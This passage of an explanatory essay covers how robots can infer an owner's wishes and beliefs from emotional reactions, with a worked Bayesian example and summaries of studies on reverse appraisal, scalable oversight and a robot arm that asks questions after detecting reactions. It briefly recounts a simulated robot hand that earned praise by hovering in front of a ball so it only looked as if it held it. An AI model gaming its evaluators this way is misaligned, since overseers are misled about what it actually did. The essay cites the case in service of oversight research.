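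Money can replace ratings, as it did in the taxi game. Cui and colleagues suggest that a decoder trained this way would be even more effective if it were trained on a particular person. But payment works only where the experimenter decides how much success is worth. At home, the robot is trying to discover the owner's own preferences about pianos, which payment can't set, so a few honest answers from the owner would be more useful.

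### Inferring beliefs and wishes together

When nobody has measured the observer's expectations, software can try to infer them along with the observer's wishes. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes this as "reverse appraisal", a term from de Melo and colleagues, and gives the rule

P(belief, desire | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | belief, desire, outcome) × P(belief, desire)

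The last factor is the prior, or what the software assumes before it sees the reaction. It can matter more than the reaction. Suppose the robot puts the tray on the table and the owner is startled. Startle depends only on belief here, with a probability of 90% if the owner expected the piano and 10% if not. The designer assumes that people mostly expect what they want:

| Owner wants | Owner expects | Prior | Probability of startle | After the startle |
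|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | table | 45% | 10% | 9% |
| piano | piano | 45% | 90% | 81% |
| table | piano | 5% | 90% | 9% |
| piano | table | 5% | 10% | 1% |

The software now assigns an 82% probability to the owner wanting the tray on the piano. The startle was evidence only of what the owner believed, but it changed the estimate of what the owner wanted because the prior linked the two. If the designer had made wishes and beliefs independent, with 25% in each row, the two wishes would have remained equally likely. A reaction that depends on the wish would help even with the first prior. If the owner then smiled, and smiles are four times as likely when the tray is where the owner wants it, the probability that the owner wants it on the table would rise from 18% to 47%.

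In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can infer someone's beliefs and desires together from her expressions. Participants read about Grace, who hears of a plane crash on a route that her coworker John often flies. They then learned whether John had died and saw Grace's face. From this one expression, they could tell whether she had wanted him to live, but they identified the right combination of wish and belief in only two of eight conditions. Another group, who also saw her face before she knew the outcome, rated the right combination highest in all eight. For example, if Grace looked relieved at first and upset afterwards, she must have believed something false.

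This is encouraging for a robot that can record its owner when it picks up the tray and again when it sets the tray down. But the experiment has a large limitation, because the researchers constructed Grace's faces to fit her wishes and beliefs, and calibrated their model on what other participants thought a person in her position would look like. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 or more with people's answers, so it describes well how people interpret faces. It does not show that those interpretations are right, and real surprised faces rarely look like the textbook ones.

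Observers' actions can also be informative. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* models how people infer a game-show contestant's preferences and beliefs from a choice to split or steal a pot of money, assuming the choice was roughly rational. Similarly, an owner who lays a towel on the piano before the robot arrives reveals an expectation and perhaps a preference.

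Observers can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that earned praise for hovering in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to hold the ball. They propose to credit feedback to what the person believed had happened. In their model, feedback is a sum over features of the situation:

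feedback = sum of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present) × (how much the person likes it)

If the software is given a person's beliefs, it can work out what the person values, provided the beliefs vary enough. Suppose an owner always believes, on hearing the robot return, that it delivered the cup intact. The owner's feedback then reveals only the combined value of delivery and intactness. The software can separate the two values only if the owner at some point believes that a cup arrived broken. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs cover, in this sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

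They accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and show that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but have not tested this. Their theory treats feedback as a judgement of the whole outcome, so to apply it to a gasp, one would have to add what the owner expected beforehand.

Joint inference therefore needs assumptions about how beliefs form, how belief and desire produce a reaction, and which combinations are plausible beforehand. Learning all of these from the same reactions would run into the impossibility results of Armstrong and Mindermann. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that Shah and others tried to learn people's decision-making habits and their rewards in two separate steps and met significant practical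 difficulties. It is safer to take some of the assumptions from another source, such as a calibration session or the owner's statements.

### Asking after a reaction

A robot can also respond to a reaction by asking the person a question and using the answer as the evaluation. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that does this. Software tracks the person's facial action units and flags a possible error if more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction to one. Remarks that might be reactions can also raise a flag. The flag counts only if the arm was moving or had moved in the past three seconds. The arm then pauses and asks a yes-or-no question about how the task is going, without mentioning errors. If the person says the task is going well, the face detector temporarily becomes less sensitive.

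The researchers tested it with 28 people, who built a bench with the arm and then directed it to pack boxes. For half of them, the arm relied entirely on spoken error reports. The version that monitored reactions detected errors sooner, after an average of 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in the first task and 4.8 instead of 6.7 in the second. In both tasks, it detected every error that participants noticed, but reactions accounted for only 38.5% of its detections in the first task and 53.8% in the second. Participants reported the rest.

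Participants also preferred this version. In the bench task, their median satisfaction with how it handled errors was 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5 for the other version. They took even unnecessary questions well, seeing them as a sign that the robot was paying attention, though the published results don't include a false-alarm rate. One participant had not planned to report a mistake until the robot asked. The sessions lasted only about 50 minutes, and people may find the questions tiresome after a month of use.

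Confusing surprise with disapproval does much less harm when the robot responds by asking a question. If the doubtful observer is startled when the cup is delivered, the robot asks whether everything is all right, hears that it is, and has lost a few seconds. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a high probability of an error potential directly lowers the arm's reward, but it could trigger a question instead. If an agent makes mistakes a fifth of the time and its decoder is as accurate as the one for the maze game, only about 38% of flagged moves are wrong, so penalizing every flagged move would mostly punish correct ones. Asking about each flagged move would still be worthwhile as long as a question burdens the owner less than about 38% as much as an uncorrected mistake would.

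A robot that asks only after reactions will never ask about failures its owner has come to expect. An owner who is used to the tray landing on the piano, but still dislikes it, shows no reaction. The robot should therefore also ask occasionally when nobody has reacted. If 100 of its actions a day draw no reaction, asking about a random 3% of them means three questions a day. Over a few weeks, the answers would show how often the owner dislikes an action without reacting to it.

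Asking people for answers can also cause problems. One participant in the 2025 experiment felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. And when a person answers that all is well after a surprising success, the detector becomes less sensitive for a while, so it may miss a real error soon afterward.

The questions may change the reactions too. Janssens and colleagues wondered whether people's faces revealed so little in their experiment partly because the robot never responded to them. In Stiber and colleagues' experiment, people who worked with the questioning robot reported errors aloud sooner, after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.7 in the packing task. An owner who finds that a frown makes the robot stop and ask may start to frown on purpose. Deliberate frowns would probably be clearer signals, but a decoder calibrated on involuntary ones would need retraining.
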